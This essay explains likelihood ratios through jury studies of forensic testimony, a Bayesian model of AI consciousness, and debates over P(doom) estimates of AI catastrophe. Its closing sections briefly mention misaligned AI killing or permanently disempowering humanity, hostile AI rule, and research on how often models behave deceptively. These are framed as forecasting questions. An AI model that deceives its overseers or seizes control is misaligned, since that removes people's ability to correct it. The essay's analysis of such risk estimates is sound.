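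Thompson and Newman applied the formula to each participant's own estimates of these risks. On the tick-box scale, people gave DNA roughly the weight their estimates implied but gave shoeprints too little. They may have thought shoeprints less credible than DNA, whatever the expert reported. In *Error Rates, Likelihood Ratios, and Jury Evaluation of Forensic Evidence*, Garrett, Crozier and Grady (2020) found a similar effect among 897 lay people, who chose "guilty" less often when the evidence was a voice comparison than when it was a fingerprint.

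The random-match probability had one advantage, in that readers gave more weight to stronger shoeprint evidence. With the influence of extreme answers limited, the average effective LR rose from 1.7 at a probability of 1 in 100 to 11 at 1 in a million. When the expert gave LRs instead, the average was 4.4 for an LR of 100 and 1.3 for an LR of a million, a difference that could be due to chance. But a random-match probability can replace an LR only if a match is certain when the suspect is the source. That is not true of glass or voices, because measurements of the same source vary.

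Phrases seemed to protect people from the prosecutor's fallacy in one experiment, but this may have been because of how the test statements were worded. Participants judged whether statements such as "it is 100 times more likely that the DNA came from the defendant" correctly interpreted the testimony. Of those who had read an LR, 86% agreed with at least one such statement, compared with 78% of those who had read a match probability and 26% of those who had read a phrase. Participants tended to accept whichever statement sounded most like the testimony, and none of the statements sounded like the phrases. In a later experiment by Bali, Martire and Edmond, 84% of people who had read phrases failed to spot the fallacy, compared with 93% for LRs and 74% for match probabilities.

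People commit the fallacy much less often when nobody suggests it to them. Nance and Morris gave former jurors and members of jury pools a match probability of 1 in 25, or the equivalent LR, and asked for the probability of guilt. Only 2% of those with the match probability and 8% of those with the LR gave the fallacious answer of 96%.

Thompson and Newman point out that 32% of people who accepted only the prosecutor's version convicted, compared with 3% of those who accepted only the defence version and 15% of those who accepted neither. They infer that fallacies may play a significant part in verdicts. The influence could also run the other way, since someone already convinced of the man's guilt will more readily agree with a strong statement against him.

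### The weak evidence effect

Mild evidence for a claim can lower people's belief in it. In *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013) ran two experiments in which students and online recruits gave odds of guilt before and after reading an expert's opinion on a shoeprint. According to the National Association of Science Writers, an LR of 4.5 made participants slightly more confident of guilt, as it should, but its verbal equivalent, "weak or limited" support for the prosecution, made over half of them less confident. Slides published by Public Defenders NSW, a group of Australian defence barristers, report that this phrase typically multiplied the odds of guilt by 0.75, a cut of a quarter. Even the strongest phrase in the experiment, "very strong" support, raised the odds by no more than a third.

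Martire's group repeated the test in 2014 with a burglary case and 404 participants. The table gives the share who treated weak support for guilt as evidence of innocence.

| How the expert expressed weak support | Share who took it the wrong way |
|---|---|
| A phrase alone | 64% |
| A mark on an unnumbered line | 38% |
| A phrase with the whole verbal scale | 32% |
| A number | 13% |

A juror might reason that a guilty man would have left better evidence. An examiner's LR should already allow for that, because a surprisingly poor trace is less probable if the prosecution is right. But the experts' ratios concerned the source of the trace, while the participants gave odds of guilt. In ENFSI's example of the double-glazed window, the glass evidence supported the window as the source but also slightly supported the claim that the suspect had not kicked it in. Some participants may have reasoned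 this way. That can't explain why the phrase misled five times as many people as the number did, so the wording must have caused much of the error.

### The Aston review

*What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews 17 papers published since 1996 in which lay people or criminal-justice professionals received numerical likelihood ratios. It sorts the tests by five measures of comprehension, known as CASOC.

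| Measure | What a reader who understands does |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Gives equal weight to equally strong evidence |
| Ability | Applies what the expert explained to a new problem |
| Sensitivity | Gives more weight to stronger evidence |
| Orthodoxy | Updates as Bayes' rule requires |
| Coherence | Avoids errors such as the prosecutor's fallacy |

Morrison and colleagues concentrated on the last three measures. In most studies, participants were sensitive to the strength of the evidence in every format, but nearly all the studies compared only two values. One study that tested five values found that people responded similarly to LRs of 5 and 55, and similarly to LRs of 550, 5,500 and 550,000. The reviewers suspect that readers sort LRs into "small" and "large", with the boundary somewhere between 100 and 450. Concern about laboratory error could justify treating 550 and 550,000 alike,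 but it would not justify treating 5 and 55 alike.

Every format did badly on orthodoxy, except possibly in one study. For an LR of a million, or its equivalent in words or as a match probability, the median effective LR was often below ten. On coherence, numbers led to the weak evidence effect less often than phrases did. Phrases seemed to lead to the prosecutor's fallacy less often, though this may be due to how researchers tested for it.

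The reviewers concluded that the research does not show the best way to present an LR. Most formats produced similar results, and the designs were often unsuited to the question. In seven papers, participants were told how strongly a trace pointed to its source but were asked about guilt, which also depends on everything else in the case. Some studies took priors from one group of people and posteriors from another. Others asked for percentages, so a participant who started at 50% and went no higher than 99% could show an effective LR of at most 99. A reader who understood the expert but didn't trust him may also show a low effective LR.

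For future experiments, Morrison and colleagues recommend the following design:

- Present numerical LRs, including at least two on each side of the suspected boundary and some that favour the other hypothesis.
- Keep the case short and design it so that participants start with odds well below even. At even odds, the prosecutor's fallacy and Bayes' rule give the same answer.
- Ask the same people for prior and posterior odds about the source of the trace, without a fixed scale.
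- Ask how good they thought the testimony was, and what their odds would be if they applied the expert's LR exactly. This should separate distrust from misunderstanding.
- Show the testimony on video with a transcript, and include results that show how well the expert's method performs.
- Eventually test real judges and lawyers, and groups who deliberate together like a jury. All 17 papers tested people individually.

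Thompson and Newman had argued that the tick-box scale measures belief more accurately than typed odds. The review, which Thompson co-wrote, objects that people may choose a position on such a scale without attending to the numbers beside it. Researchers could test this by relabelling the top of the scale from ten million to a billion and seeing whether people still tick the same boxes.

### What a reporter can take from this

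Numbers are safer than phrases, particularly for weak evidence. A reporter who adds a phrase should keep the number beside it. One who has only a phrase should print the whole verbal scale, which halved the weak evidence effect in the 2014 experiment. The British regulator uses phrases that keep the form of an LR, such as "much more probable if A were true than if B were true", but none of the 17 papers tested such phrases, so their effect on readers is unknown.

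There is little evidence that explaining the fallacy helps. In *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025) showed people videoed testimony about a voice comparison with an LR of 30 or 3,000, and in some versions the expert explained what an LR means. If we leave out correct answers from people who began at even odds, 7 of the 232 who heard the explanation used exactly the LR they were given, against 2 of the 272 who didn't. About 13% of those who heard the explanation and 17% of those who didn't gave answers that matched the prosecutor's fallacy, a difference too small to count as evidence of an effect. The explanation wasn't ideal, because its first example started from even odds and its example LR was 4. A warning takes only one sentence and is worth including, but a reporter shouldn't assume that it works.

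Tables of priors and posteriors have done no better so far. In one of Nance and Morris's experiments, people given an LR of 25 had median effective LRs of 4.5 to 9.0 without a chart and 4.1 to 5.4 with one. Such charts listed priors in steps of, for example, five percentage points. At an LR of 25, a prior of 0% stays at 0% and a prior of 5% becomes 57%, so a juror who starts from one suspect among 10,000 finds no suitable row. A table that starts from the number of possible sources, as in the DNA example, avoids this problem. Bayer, Neumann and Ranadive tested a graph of this kind in 2016, but only on people who also had the verbal scale. People with the scale and no graph already had a median effective LR of about the right size, so the experiment couldn't show whether the graph helped. Morrison and colleagues want such tables in odds, which make the multiplication visible. A table can also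 include percentages, which, as one of their reviewers pointed out, more people are used to.

### Readers who can't finish the calculation

A common objection to LRs is that readers who can't do the arithmetic can't see the conclusion. Even doctors have this difficulty. *Simplifying likelihood ratios* (2002) describes LRs as one of the best measures of a test's accuracy but "seldom used", because doctors need a calculator to convert between probabilities and odds.

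The objection is a good reason for the reporter to do the arithmetic, but not to choose the reader's prior. A reader who can't multiply odds can't remove a hidden prior from a posterior. If the report on the partial DNA profile gave only "99.9%", a juror considering 10,000 possible sources couldn't work out that the probability under their own prior is 9%. A table for several priors, or a break-even prior, gives that juror an answer without calculation.

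It also helps readers to express a likelihood ratio as a count of people. A report on the partial profile could state: "About one unrelated person in 1,000 would match. If 10,000 people could have left this DNA, about ten others would match too, so on this evidence alone the chance that the DNA is the suspect's is about 9%. If only 100 people could have left it, the chance is about 91%." This method works best for a single finding. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, note that such counts are the accepted standard for explaining one diagnostic test but may be less suitable for several tests in sequence, where one can simply multiply the LRs.

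We still don't know whether readers would make better decisions from a posterior with its prior stated. Morrison and colleagues assumed that experts should use LRs and considered only studies that included them. Earlier reviews compared LRs with stated posteriors and with verdicts such as "identification", but their results were too mixed to show whether LRs are harder to understand.

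## A worked case: the evidence on whether AI systems are conscious

Nobody can directly observe whether a language model has experiences, and researchers disagree about what would count as evidence. In January 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities and several co-authors published the Digital Consciousness Model, which weighs the evidence without first settling that disagreement. They calculate the probability that each of four kinds of system is conscious, but ask readers to look at the strength of the evidence rather than rely on those probabilities. Their results show how well that strength can be separated from the priors on such a disputed question.

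### From indicators to consciousness

The model combines 13 views about what makes a system conscious or how to tell whether it is. Some are established theories, such as Global Workspace Theory, which links consciousness to a central store that broadcasts information to many specialised processes. Others are informal. The Person-like view is based on whether interacting with the system feels like interacting with a person, and the Biological Analogy view on how closely the system resembles living organisms.

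Each view treats some of 20 general features, such as selective attention, as evidence for or against consciousness. Evidence for the features comes from 206 indicators, which are questions an expert can answer about a particular system, for example whether it suppresses distractions while focused on a task. The link from indicators to features is the same for every view, and only the link from features to consciousness differs.

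The developers set the strength of each link with two verbal grades. "Support" is how many times more common a feature is in conscious systems than in others, and "demandingness" is how rarely a system that isn't conscious has it. For both, weak means 1.5, moderate 3, strong 8 and overwhelming 50.

Suppose a feature is strongly demanding and gives strong support. The odds that a non-conscious system has it are 1 to 8, or 11%. For strongly demanding features, the model triples the support from 8 to 24 and multiplies the odds by 24, so the odds that a conscious system has the feature are 3 to 1, or 75%. Finding the feature gives a likelihood ratio of 75/11, about 6.7, and finding it absent gives 25/89, about 0.3.

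This conversion makes the verbal grades an unreliable guide to the LR. The developers define weak support as an LR of 1.5, but a feature that gives only weak support and is overwhelmingly demanding has an LR of about 10, more than the "strong" feature in the example. They also tested merging the nine grades on each scale into five. The direction of the evidence stayed the same, but the posterior for humans under Global Workspace Theory fell from about 80% to about 40%. At the prior they used, this means the LR fell from 20 to about 3.

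The model also treats indicators as independent once the feature above them is fixed, which the developers admit is unrealistic. They reduce the resulting error by grouping related indicators into subfeatures. Passing twenty grammar tests may leave no doubt that a system has mastered syntax, but syntax still counts only once as evidence of language ability. If both its grades were strong, syntax could contribute an LR of at most 6.7, however many grammar tests the system passed.

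### Who rated the systems

The developers collected 16 expert surveys on the language models of 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, but only six of the experts answered every question. They had two surveys on chickens and one each on humans and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed fixed scripts. They filled in the human and ELIZA surveys themselves because they thought the answers were uncontroversial. The outside experts knew about the systems' capacities but were not necessarily specialists in consciousness.

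For each indicator, the developers averaged the experts' probabilities that the system has it. They then generated hundreds of random sets of indicators to match those probabilities and ran the model on each set. A separate group of 13 consciousness experts rated the plausibility of the views from 0 to 10, and the developers used the average ratings as weights.

The experts disagreed sharply on the ratings behind those averages. Biological Analogy averaged 5.5, but three experts gave it 9 and two gave it 0. It would have a quarter of the total weight if the weights came only from the ratings of one of the three experts who gave it 9, and none if they came only from either expert who gave it 0. The average ratings gave the views weights from about 3% to 11%, compared with 7.7% each under equal weighting. The choice of weights still made little difference to the results, moving the posterior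 for chickens from 0.47 to 0.49 and leaving the other three systems' posteriors unchanged.

### Posteriors and likelihood ratios

The prior for every system was 1/6, or odds of 1 to 5. The developers derived their likelihood ratios by dividing the posterior odds by the prior odds. The last column repeats that division using their reported posteriors.

| System | Posterior | Published LR | LR from the posterior |
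|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.85 | 28.33 | 28.3 |
| Chickens | 0.49 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| 2024 language models | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The ELIZA figures don't match. A likelihood ratio of 0.05 corresponds to a posterior of 0.01, so the developers probably rounded 0.006 up to 0.01 before dividing. The two decimal places in 28.33 are also spurious, because a posterior that rounds to 0.85 could give anything from 27 to 29.5.

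The evidence against consciousness in 2024 language models is weak. That evidence is about 2.3 times as probable if they are not conscious as if they are, which makes it slightly weaker than James's four heads and a tail. For comparison, someone who started at 1% and had only the indicator evidence for humans would end up 22% sure that humans are conscious. The developers point out that their model leaves out introspection, which is how people know that they are conscious, and that it lacks good indicators for some views of consciousness.

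### Why the developers disown the posteriors

The developers say it would be a mistake to conclude that language models have an 8% chance of being conscious. They chose a prior of 1/6 partly because it spreads the systems' posteriors far enough apart to compare easily, and they don't claim it is correct. If the likelihood ratio of 0.43 is right, a reader who starts at 50% should end at 30%, and one who starts at 1% should end at 0.4%.

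They tentatively endorse three other results: the direction in which the evidence moves the probability, how strongly it does so, and the ranking of the systems. When they repeated the analysis with priors from 10% to 90%, the directions and the ranking held. But the ranking assumes the same prior for every system. Someone whose prior odds for language models were more than about 11 times their prior odds for chickens would still think, after seeing the evidence, that language models were more likely than chickens to be conscious.

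The exception was the "pure" version of recurrent processing theory, which links consciousness to repeated feedback loops in a system's processing. The developers ran it with two priors that both averaged 50%, one held more firmly than the other. For language models, the evidence raised the probability of consciousness under the looser prior and lowered it under the firmer one. They suspect that uncertainty within the view mattered more when the prior was looser.

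That explanation is doubtful. When the model assesses a single system, only the average of the prior affects the posterior, so the two runs should have agreed. Within one view, the same evidence can't have an LR above 1 for one reader and below 1 for another. The LR was probably close to 1, with random variation between simulations pushing the estimate above or below 1.

### How averaging over rival theories brings the prior back

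The LRs for all the views together are harder to determine. The developers report that raising the prior for humans from 1/6 to 50% raises the posterior to 0.95. They don't convert that figure to an LR, but from even odds it implies an LR of 19, not 28. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because a posterior that rounds to 0.95 implies an LR of at most about 21.

The likely cause is the way they combine the views, which they describe as a weighted average of the views' posteriors. Such an average doesn't correspond to any fixed LR, even if each view has one. The table shows this for language models under only two views, weighted equally. At the developers' prior, Cognitive Complexity, which looks for rich and interconnected processing, gave a posterior of 57%, an LR of about 6.6. Biological Analogy gave 2%, an LR of about 0.1.

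| Prior | Cognitive Complexity | Biological Analogy | Average | LR implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 3.3 |
| 1/6 | 57% | 2% | 29.5% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 87% | 9% | 48% | 0.93 |
| 90% | 98% | 48% | 73% | 0.30 |

Neither view's LR changes, but the combined LR falls by a factor of 11, from above 1 to below 1. A reader who starts at 1/6 would conclude that the evidence favours consciousness, while one who starts at 50% would conclude that it slightly disfavours consciousness.

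The combined LR is an average of the views' LRs, with each view weighted by its plausibility times the probability it gives, after the evidence, that the system is not conscious. At a low prior, every view still implies that the system is probably not conscious, so the weights are close to the plausibility ratings and Cognitive Complexity's large LR dominates. At a high prior, Cognitive Complexity puts the probability of consciousness near 1 and has hardly any weight left, so the combined LR moves towards that of the sceptical view. Raising the prior therefore lowers the combined LR unless all the views have the same LR.

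Averaging the 13 views explains only part of the drop in the human likelihood ratio (LR) from 28 to 19. The views' posteriors for humans ranged from 60% to 96% at the developers' prior, with an average of 85%. Averaging would lower the LR most if every view were at either 60% or 96%, and even then the average posterior from even odds would be 95.8%, an LR of 23. Averaging over the varied runs within each view could lower it further, as could errors in the simulation.

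The published figures may not be averages. For language models, four of the 13 views ended above 1/6, one of them at 57%, and none of the other nine ended below about 2%, so an equal-weight average would be at least 9%, not 8%. The developers' charts mark medians, so 8% is probably the median of all the views' runs pooled together. A pooled median would avoid the drift, because changing the prior doesn't change the order of the runs. If the human figures are also medians, simulation error is the best remaining explanation for the gap. But a median doesn't reflect how strongly the minority of views favours consciousness, and here the average would imply an LR of at least 0.5.

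### One ratio for each view

Reporting a separate likelihood ratio for each view avoids the problem. The developers publish each view's posterior at the prior of 1/6, so the ratios are easy to calculate. The table gives the extremes.

| System | Lowest LR | Highest LR | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 7.5 (Recurrent Processing, pure) | About 120 (Biological Analogy) | For consciousness on all 13 views |
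| Chickens | 1.25 (Higher-Order Thought) | 23 (Embodied Agency) | For consciousness on all 13 views |
| 2024 language models | About 0.1 (Biological Analogy and Field Mechanisms) | 6.6 (Cognitive Complexity) | For on 4 views, against on 9 |
| ELIZA | Below 0.15 | 0.15 (Recurrent Processing, pure) | Against consciousness on all 13 views |

For humans, chickens and ELIZA, the direction of the evidence does not depend on the prior or on the weights given to the 13 views, but for language models it depends on the weights. The developers' main finding, that the evidence is against consciousness in 2024 language models, is therefore less robust than their tests with different priors suggest. The ranking is also less robust, because language models rank above chickens on Cognitive Complexity and on the Person-like view.

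A fair summary for language models might read: "Assuming consciousness depends on biological similarity, the evidence is about ten times as probable if these models are not conscious as if they are. Assuming it depends on cognitive complexity, the evidence is about seven times as probable if they are conscious as if they are not. The evidence favours consciousness under four of the 13 views we considered and counts against it under nine." Readers can apply their own prior under whichever view they accept. Those who accept several can calculate a posterior under each and weight the results, as the developers do, but with their own numbers.

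*Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness*, a blog post about the model, calls for an app in which readers could enter their own weights and get customised LRs. Readers would also have to enter a prior, because a combined LR calculated from averaged posteriors depends on the prior. Getting a combined LR that doesn't depend on the prior requires averaging the probability of the evidence across views under each hypothesis, then dividing one average by the other, as with the two models of glass.

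Combining the views' LRs requires knowing how probable each view made the evidence, as well as its LR. If Cognitive Complexity and Biological Analogy made the evidence equally probable in a system that isn't conscious, their combined LR would be 3.4. If Biological Analogy made the evidence ten times as probable in such a system as Cognitive Complexity did, the combined LR would be 0.7. The developers' guesses about how common each feature is among systems that aren't conscious would then partly determine which theory of consciousness to believe. Nobody has a sample of systems known not to be conscious, so the developers have little basis for those guesses, and nobody can calibrate the model's LRs.

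Readers who supply their own weights can also go wrong. A commenter on *digital consciousness model results and key takeaways*, a summary post, complains that people guess the weights on rival models without looking at what those models imply. The commenter's example is research on animal welfare that gave three models weights of 30%, 10% and 60%. The same complaint applies to ratings from 0 to 10. Field Mechanisms, which ties consciousness to electromagnetic fields, had the lowest average rating, 1.7, which converts to a weight of 3%. An expert who thinks a theory has one chance in a thousand of being true can't express that on a scale whose lowest score above zero is 1.

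The 13 views also leave out several positions, including panpsychism, which holds that consciousness is a basic property of matter, and any theory nobody has thought of yet. The developers considered adding an "unknown theory" but had no way to decide its weight or what it would predict. Adding a view could change the combined LR for language models but would not change the other views' LRs.

### A second model and a wider range

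Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, built another Bayesian model of AI consciousness. The team includes researchers from Google DeepMind, Rethink Priorities and several universities. They sort theories by the level of description each considers important: a system's behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, its organisation as a living body, or its interaction with an environment. Users enter how strongly they believe each level matters and how they interpret the indicators at that level, and the model averages the results across levels.

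For current language models, the probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. The odds at the two ends differ by a factor of about 400. Chandaria and colleagues say that the weights on the levels affected the result as much as the reading of the evidence did, and they warn that the range illustrates sensitivity to assumptions and is not an empirical estimate. An interactive tool lets readers enter their own settings, which partly meets the request in the blog post.

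Chandaria and colleagues want assessments reported as aggregated probabilities, with the assumptions behind them stated. A reader who disagrees with those assumptions can't correct the final figure, because the weighted average mixes the assumptions with the evidence. Publishing a likelihood ratio for each of the five levels alongside the overall probability would let that reader recalculate it with different weights and a different prior.

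## Reporting evidence about AI catastrophe

People who discuss whether AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity usually report a posterior, which they call P(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Readers can't tell how much of each figure comes from evidence and how much from the prior, so some writers on AI risk would rather exchange likelihood ratios.

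### The case against quoting P(doom)

The proposal came up in an argument about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building a superintelligence with current methods would kill everyone. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book, called them overconfident and put his own probability of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply by an alignment researcher at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, objects that the reviewer knew almost nothing about the experiences and priors that had led the two to their posteriors. It recommends arguing about the ideas instead of whether somebody has the right final number.

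A commenter in the discussion that followed thought it would be fine if the same evidence moved Yudkowsky from 80% to 99% and the reviewer from 0.2% to 5%.

| Reader | Prior | Prior odds | Posterior | Posterior odds | LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 80% | 4 | 99% | 99 | 25 |
| The reviewer | 0.2% | 0.0020 | 5% | 0.053 | 26 |

Both moves imply a likelihood ratio of about 25. On these invented numbers, the two men agree about the strength of the evidence and disagree only in their priors. A report that gave the likelihood ratio would be useful to both.

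The same two posteriors also fit a very different explanation. If both men had started at 10%, moving to 99% would require an LR of about 890, and moving to 5% would require one of about 0.5. They would then disagree about whether the evidence points towards catastrophe at all. Readers can't tell from the posteriors alone which explanation is true.

Another participant in the thread thought the second story was more common, arguing that gaps as wide as 99% against 5% usually start from a disagreement about what some piece of evidence means. Suppose a man has had two best friends in his life and one was murdered, so he puts his own chance of being murdered at 50%. He may call that a prior, but he and his critics disagree about how much one murder should change the estimate. The participant's example from AI was the analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants,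 yet humans ended up with many other goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to go wrong in a similar way. Two people can both accept the analogy, but it may raise one's estimate a little and the other's a lot.

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows where those two people differ. Let s be the probability that evolution and AI training are alike enough for both to give the same result. If they aren't alike, treat what happened in evolution as a coin toss that has no bearing on AI. Evolution's failure to pass on its "goal" then has a probability of s + (1 − s)/2 if AI training fails too, and (1 − s)/2 if it succeeds, which gives

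LR = (1 + s) / (1 − s)

Someone who puts s at 20% gets an LR of 1.5, which raises a 10% prior to 14%, while someone who puts s at 87.5% gets an LR of 15, which raises the same prior to 63%. The reviewer complained that the book did not deal with the differences between evolution and reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers use on AI. In this model, that is a complaint about s, and arguing about s is much more useful than arguing about 2.6% versus 99%.

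Reporting a likelihood ratio doesn't end the argument, because the reader may reject the likelihoods. The reporter also has to say what the evidence is. In the comments on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, one reader complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never explain why they are so much more certain than other researchers who also know of no alignment method that works, and wanted at least a summary of what had persuaded the pair.

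Both sides of the thread agreed that posteriors matter for behaviour, and the commenter who preferred LRs accepted that you need someone's posterior to predict what they will do. But people with different posteriors can still agree on much of what should be done. The reviewer's posterior for an AI catastrophe is 2.6%, yet he thinks the world should do a lot more to prevent one. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about measures as drastic as a global ban.

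### A forecaster who withdrew his Bayes factors

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, tried to use Bayes factors to estimate the probability of AI doom and later decided he had been wrong. In June 2025 he worked through the Doom Train, a list of 11 claims that would each undermine the case for doom if true, such as that human-level AI isn't coming soon or that intelligence brings moral goodness. He gave most of the claims a probability and combined them. The result seemed far too high to him, so he reduced it with three "Bayes factors". In the first version of his post, *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, they lowered his estimate from 30.63% to 2.76%. Within two weeks he had revised the figures to 37.5% and 3.38%.

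| Consideration | Factor in 2025 | Treatment in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Past predictions of humanity's doom have all failed | 0.75 | Dropped |
| Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, expect no catastrophe | 0.2 | Replaced by a weighted average |
| AI developers and government officials seem unworried | 0.6 | Dropped |

The three factors multiply to 0.09, or about 1/11. Robins multiplied his probability of 37.5% by 0.09 and got 3.38%, but Bayes' rule multiplies the odds. A probability of 37.5% corresponds to odds of 0.6, and multiplying those by 0.09 gives odds of 0.054, or a probability of 5.1%. Updating from 37.5% to 3.38% would require a combined factor of about 1/17, so this error made the evidence look about one and a half times as strong as he had judged it to be.

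The choice of factors was a bigger problem. Jason, a commenter, pointed out that the factors largely drove the result, and guessed that Robins might have chosen others if his first figure had come out differently. By his own account, Robins already believed the answer was between 1% and 5% before he started writing. ENFSI wants examiners to write down their probabilities before they see the results to guard against this kind of influence. The factors also changed easily in conversation. In a debate with Liron Shapira, who devised the Doom Train, Robins revised them and his estimate rose from about 3% to 8%, according to Shapira's *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*. If the 37.5% had stayed the same, the combined factor would have weakened from 1/17 to about 1/7 in an hour.

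Robins (2026) called the whole approach "completely wrong" in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, and his reasons differ from factor to factor.

Predictions that the world would end before 2025 would have failed whether AI is going to destroy humanity in 2040 or is harmless, so their failure has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between those two hypotheses. The rate at which such warnings come true is low, but it is a base rate and belongs in the prior.

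Robins gave two other reasons for dropping this factor. The first was that most past prophets were cranks, whereas the people who warn about AI include leading experts in the field, and he could think of only one comparable case, nuclear weapons. The second was that nobody could ever observe a past human extinction, so its absence is not evidence either way. The second reason applies to fewer cases than he thought, because his 2025 list of failed prophets included Malthusians and people who expected permanent world dictatorship, and a global famine or a dictatorship would have left plenty of survivors to notice it.

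**Unworried insiders.** This factor came closest to being a real Bayes factor, because Robins compared how likely developers would be to believe their work was safe if it was safe and if it was dangerous. He thought the belief more likely if the work was safe, but he didn't state the two probabilities. A factor of 0.6 could mean, for instance, that insiders would keep quiet with a probability of 0.9 if AI is safe and 0.54 if it isn't.

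Stating the probabilities of insiders' silence would have committed Robins to an LR for their warnings too. If insiders would stay silent with a probability of 0.9 if AI is safe and 0.54 if it is dangerous, they would speak out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.46, so public warnings from them would have an LR of 4.6 for danger. Robins reports that by August 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to help slow the pace of development. He could have reversed the factor and counted the statement as evidence of danger, but he set the factor aside because developers who see the danger may carry on anyway, for the sake of the benefits or because their rivals won't stop. That is a reasonable view, but it implies that the 1,300 signatures have an LR of 1 as well, because if silence is equally probable under both hypotheses, so is speaking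 out.

### Why another forecaster's estimate is not a likelihood ratio

The superforecasters' factor of 0.2 had the largest effect, and Robins still thinks their opinion is strong evidence against his own. In 2025 he relied on a Forecasting Research Institute study in which a group of AI sceptics that included nearly all of the superforecasters gave AI catastrophe an average probability of 0.12%.

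That 0.12% is a posterior, so it already includes the sceptics' prior. Suppose a forecaster began at 0.1%, because almost nothing wipes out a species as widespread as ours, and the arguments about AI moved her to 0.12%. Her likelihood ratio is 1.2 in favour of catastrophe. If someone hears "0.12%" and divides his own odds of catastrophe by five, he updates in the opposite direction from the evidence she saw.

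Her report can still count as evidence, but its LR depends on how likely forecasters like her would be to give such a low number if a catastrophe were coming and if it weren't. For an LR of 0.2, they would have to be five times as likely to give it if no catastrophe were coming. If they would be equally likely to give it in both cases, because no question they have practised on ended in extinction, the LR is 1. Another commenter, Jeroen Willems, noted that the study had deliberately looked for forecasters who were sceptical about AI. Such a group would almost certainly give a low average whether or not a catastrophe were coming, so the LR of that average is close to 1.

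The forecasters had also read many of the same arguments as Robins, so part of their opinion was already in his 37.5%.

In 2026 Robins accepted that Bayes' rule doesn't determine how far to move towards another person's estimate unless you have a model of how that person arrives at it. He switched to a weighted average of his own estimate and the superforecasters'. His figure from the Doom Train was now 42.22%, and the median superforecaster in a new survey gave 0.88%. With 60% of the weight on the superforecasters, the average is 17.42%.

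| Method | Result from 42.22% and 0.88% |
|---|---|
| 60–40 average of the probabilities | 17.4% |
| 60–40 average of the log-odds | 4.9% |
| 80–20 average of the probabilities | 9.1% |

Robins says that the 60% is largely arbitrary and that he could have averaged on a logarithmic scale. Doing so would have cut his answer by more than two thirds. The two inputs also describe different events, since the survey question was about AI killing at least 10% of humanity by 2050, while the Doom Train includes some outcomes that leave everyone alive, such as permanent rule by a hostile AI.

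Robins gave the superforecasters less weight than before partly because they had put a probability of only 2.3% on AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did. Events that calibrated forecasters rate at 2.3% happen about once in 43 questions, so one such miss would be decent evidence of bias if Robins had picked the question at random. But he probably remembered it because it was a miss, and their full record on AI questions would be much better evidence.

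Robins's second post gives both inputs to the 60%, so a reader who disagrees with that figure can at least recalculate it. Disagreeing with the 42.22% means going back through the whole train.

### Numbers without a track record

Some critics reject probabilities of AI catastrophe altogether. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters can base a probability on past cases or a well-tested theory, but neither exists for AI extinction, so the figures look more authoritative than they are. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes the related point that a 15% chance of AI wiping out humanity sounds like a statement about the world, but nobody can calibrate it against outcomes.

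Nobody can check a posterior probability or a likelihood ratio for AI catastrophe, so the thread's move from posteriors to likelihood ratios would only replace one untestable number with another. But researchers can check likelihood ratios about what *Not Even Wrong* calls proximate estimates, which it separates from the ultimate estimate. For COVID-19, the infection fatality rate was the ultimate estimate, while hospitalisation rates were proximate. For AI, the proximate questions include when models behave deceptively and how often current alignment methods fail, and researchers can collect outcomes on those.

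### Two frameworks and one record

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that even an ideal Bayesian with unlimited computing power couldn't settle P(doom). The essay calls a probability canonical if every reasonable scientific framework gives about the same value on the available evidence. The chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth is canonical, because routine measurements of orbits bear directly on it and would correct anyone's prior. The essay claims that AI development provides no such measurements. Its two example frameworks come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and Yudkowsky, who answered with a parable about an incoming asteroid. According to the essay, both fit the record so far equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1 and the evidence leaves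 each person's probabilities about where they were.

A Bayesian can average over many models instead of choosing between two extremes. According to the essay, though, the moderate models may not steady the result, because the framework determines which theories are simple. In the formal theory the essay uses, each extra bit needed to state a theory halves its prior, so a framework can penalise a whole group of models at once.

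Suppose one group of models puts the probability of doom at 90% and another puts it at 1%. One person's framework describes the high-risk group in five fewer bits than the low-risk group, which gives the high-risk group 32 times the weight. Another person's framework does the reverse. Averaging over both groups, the first person's P(doom) is 87% and the second's is 4%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 in favor of the high-risk group would raise the second person's estimate to 87%. Any amount of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the gap between them unchanged.

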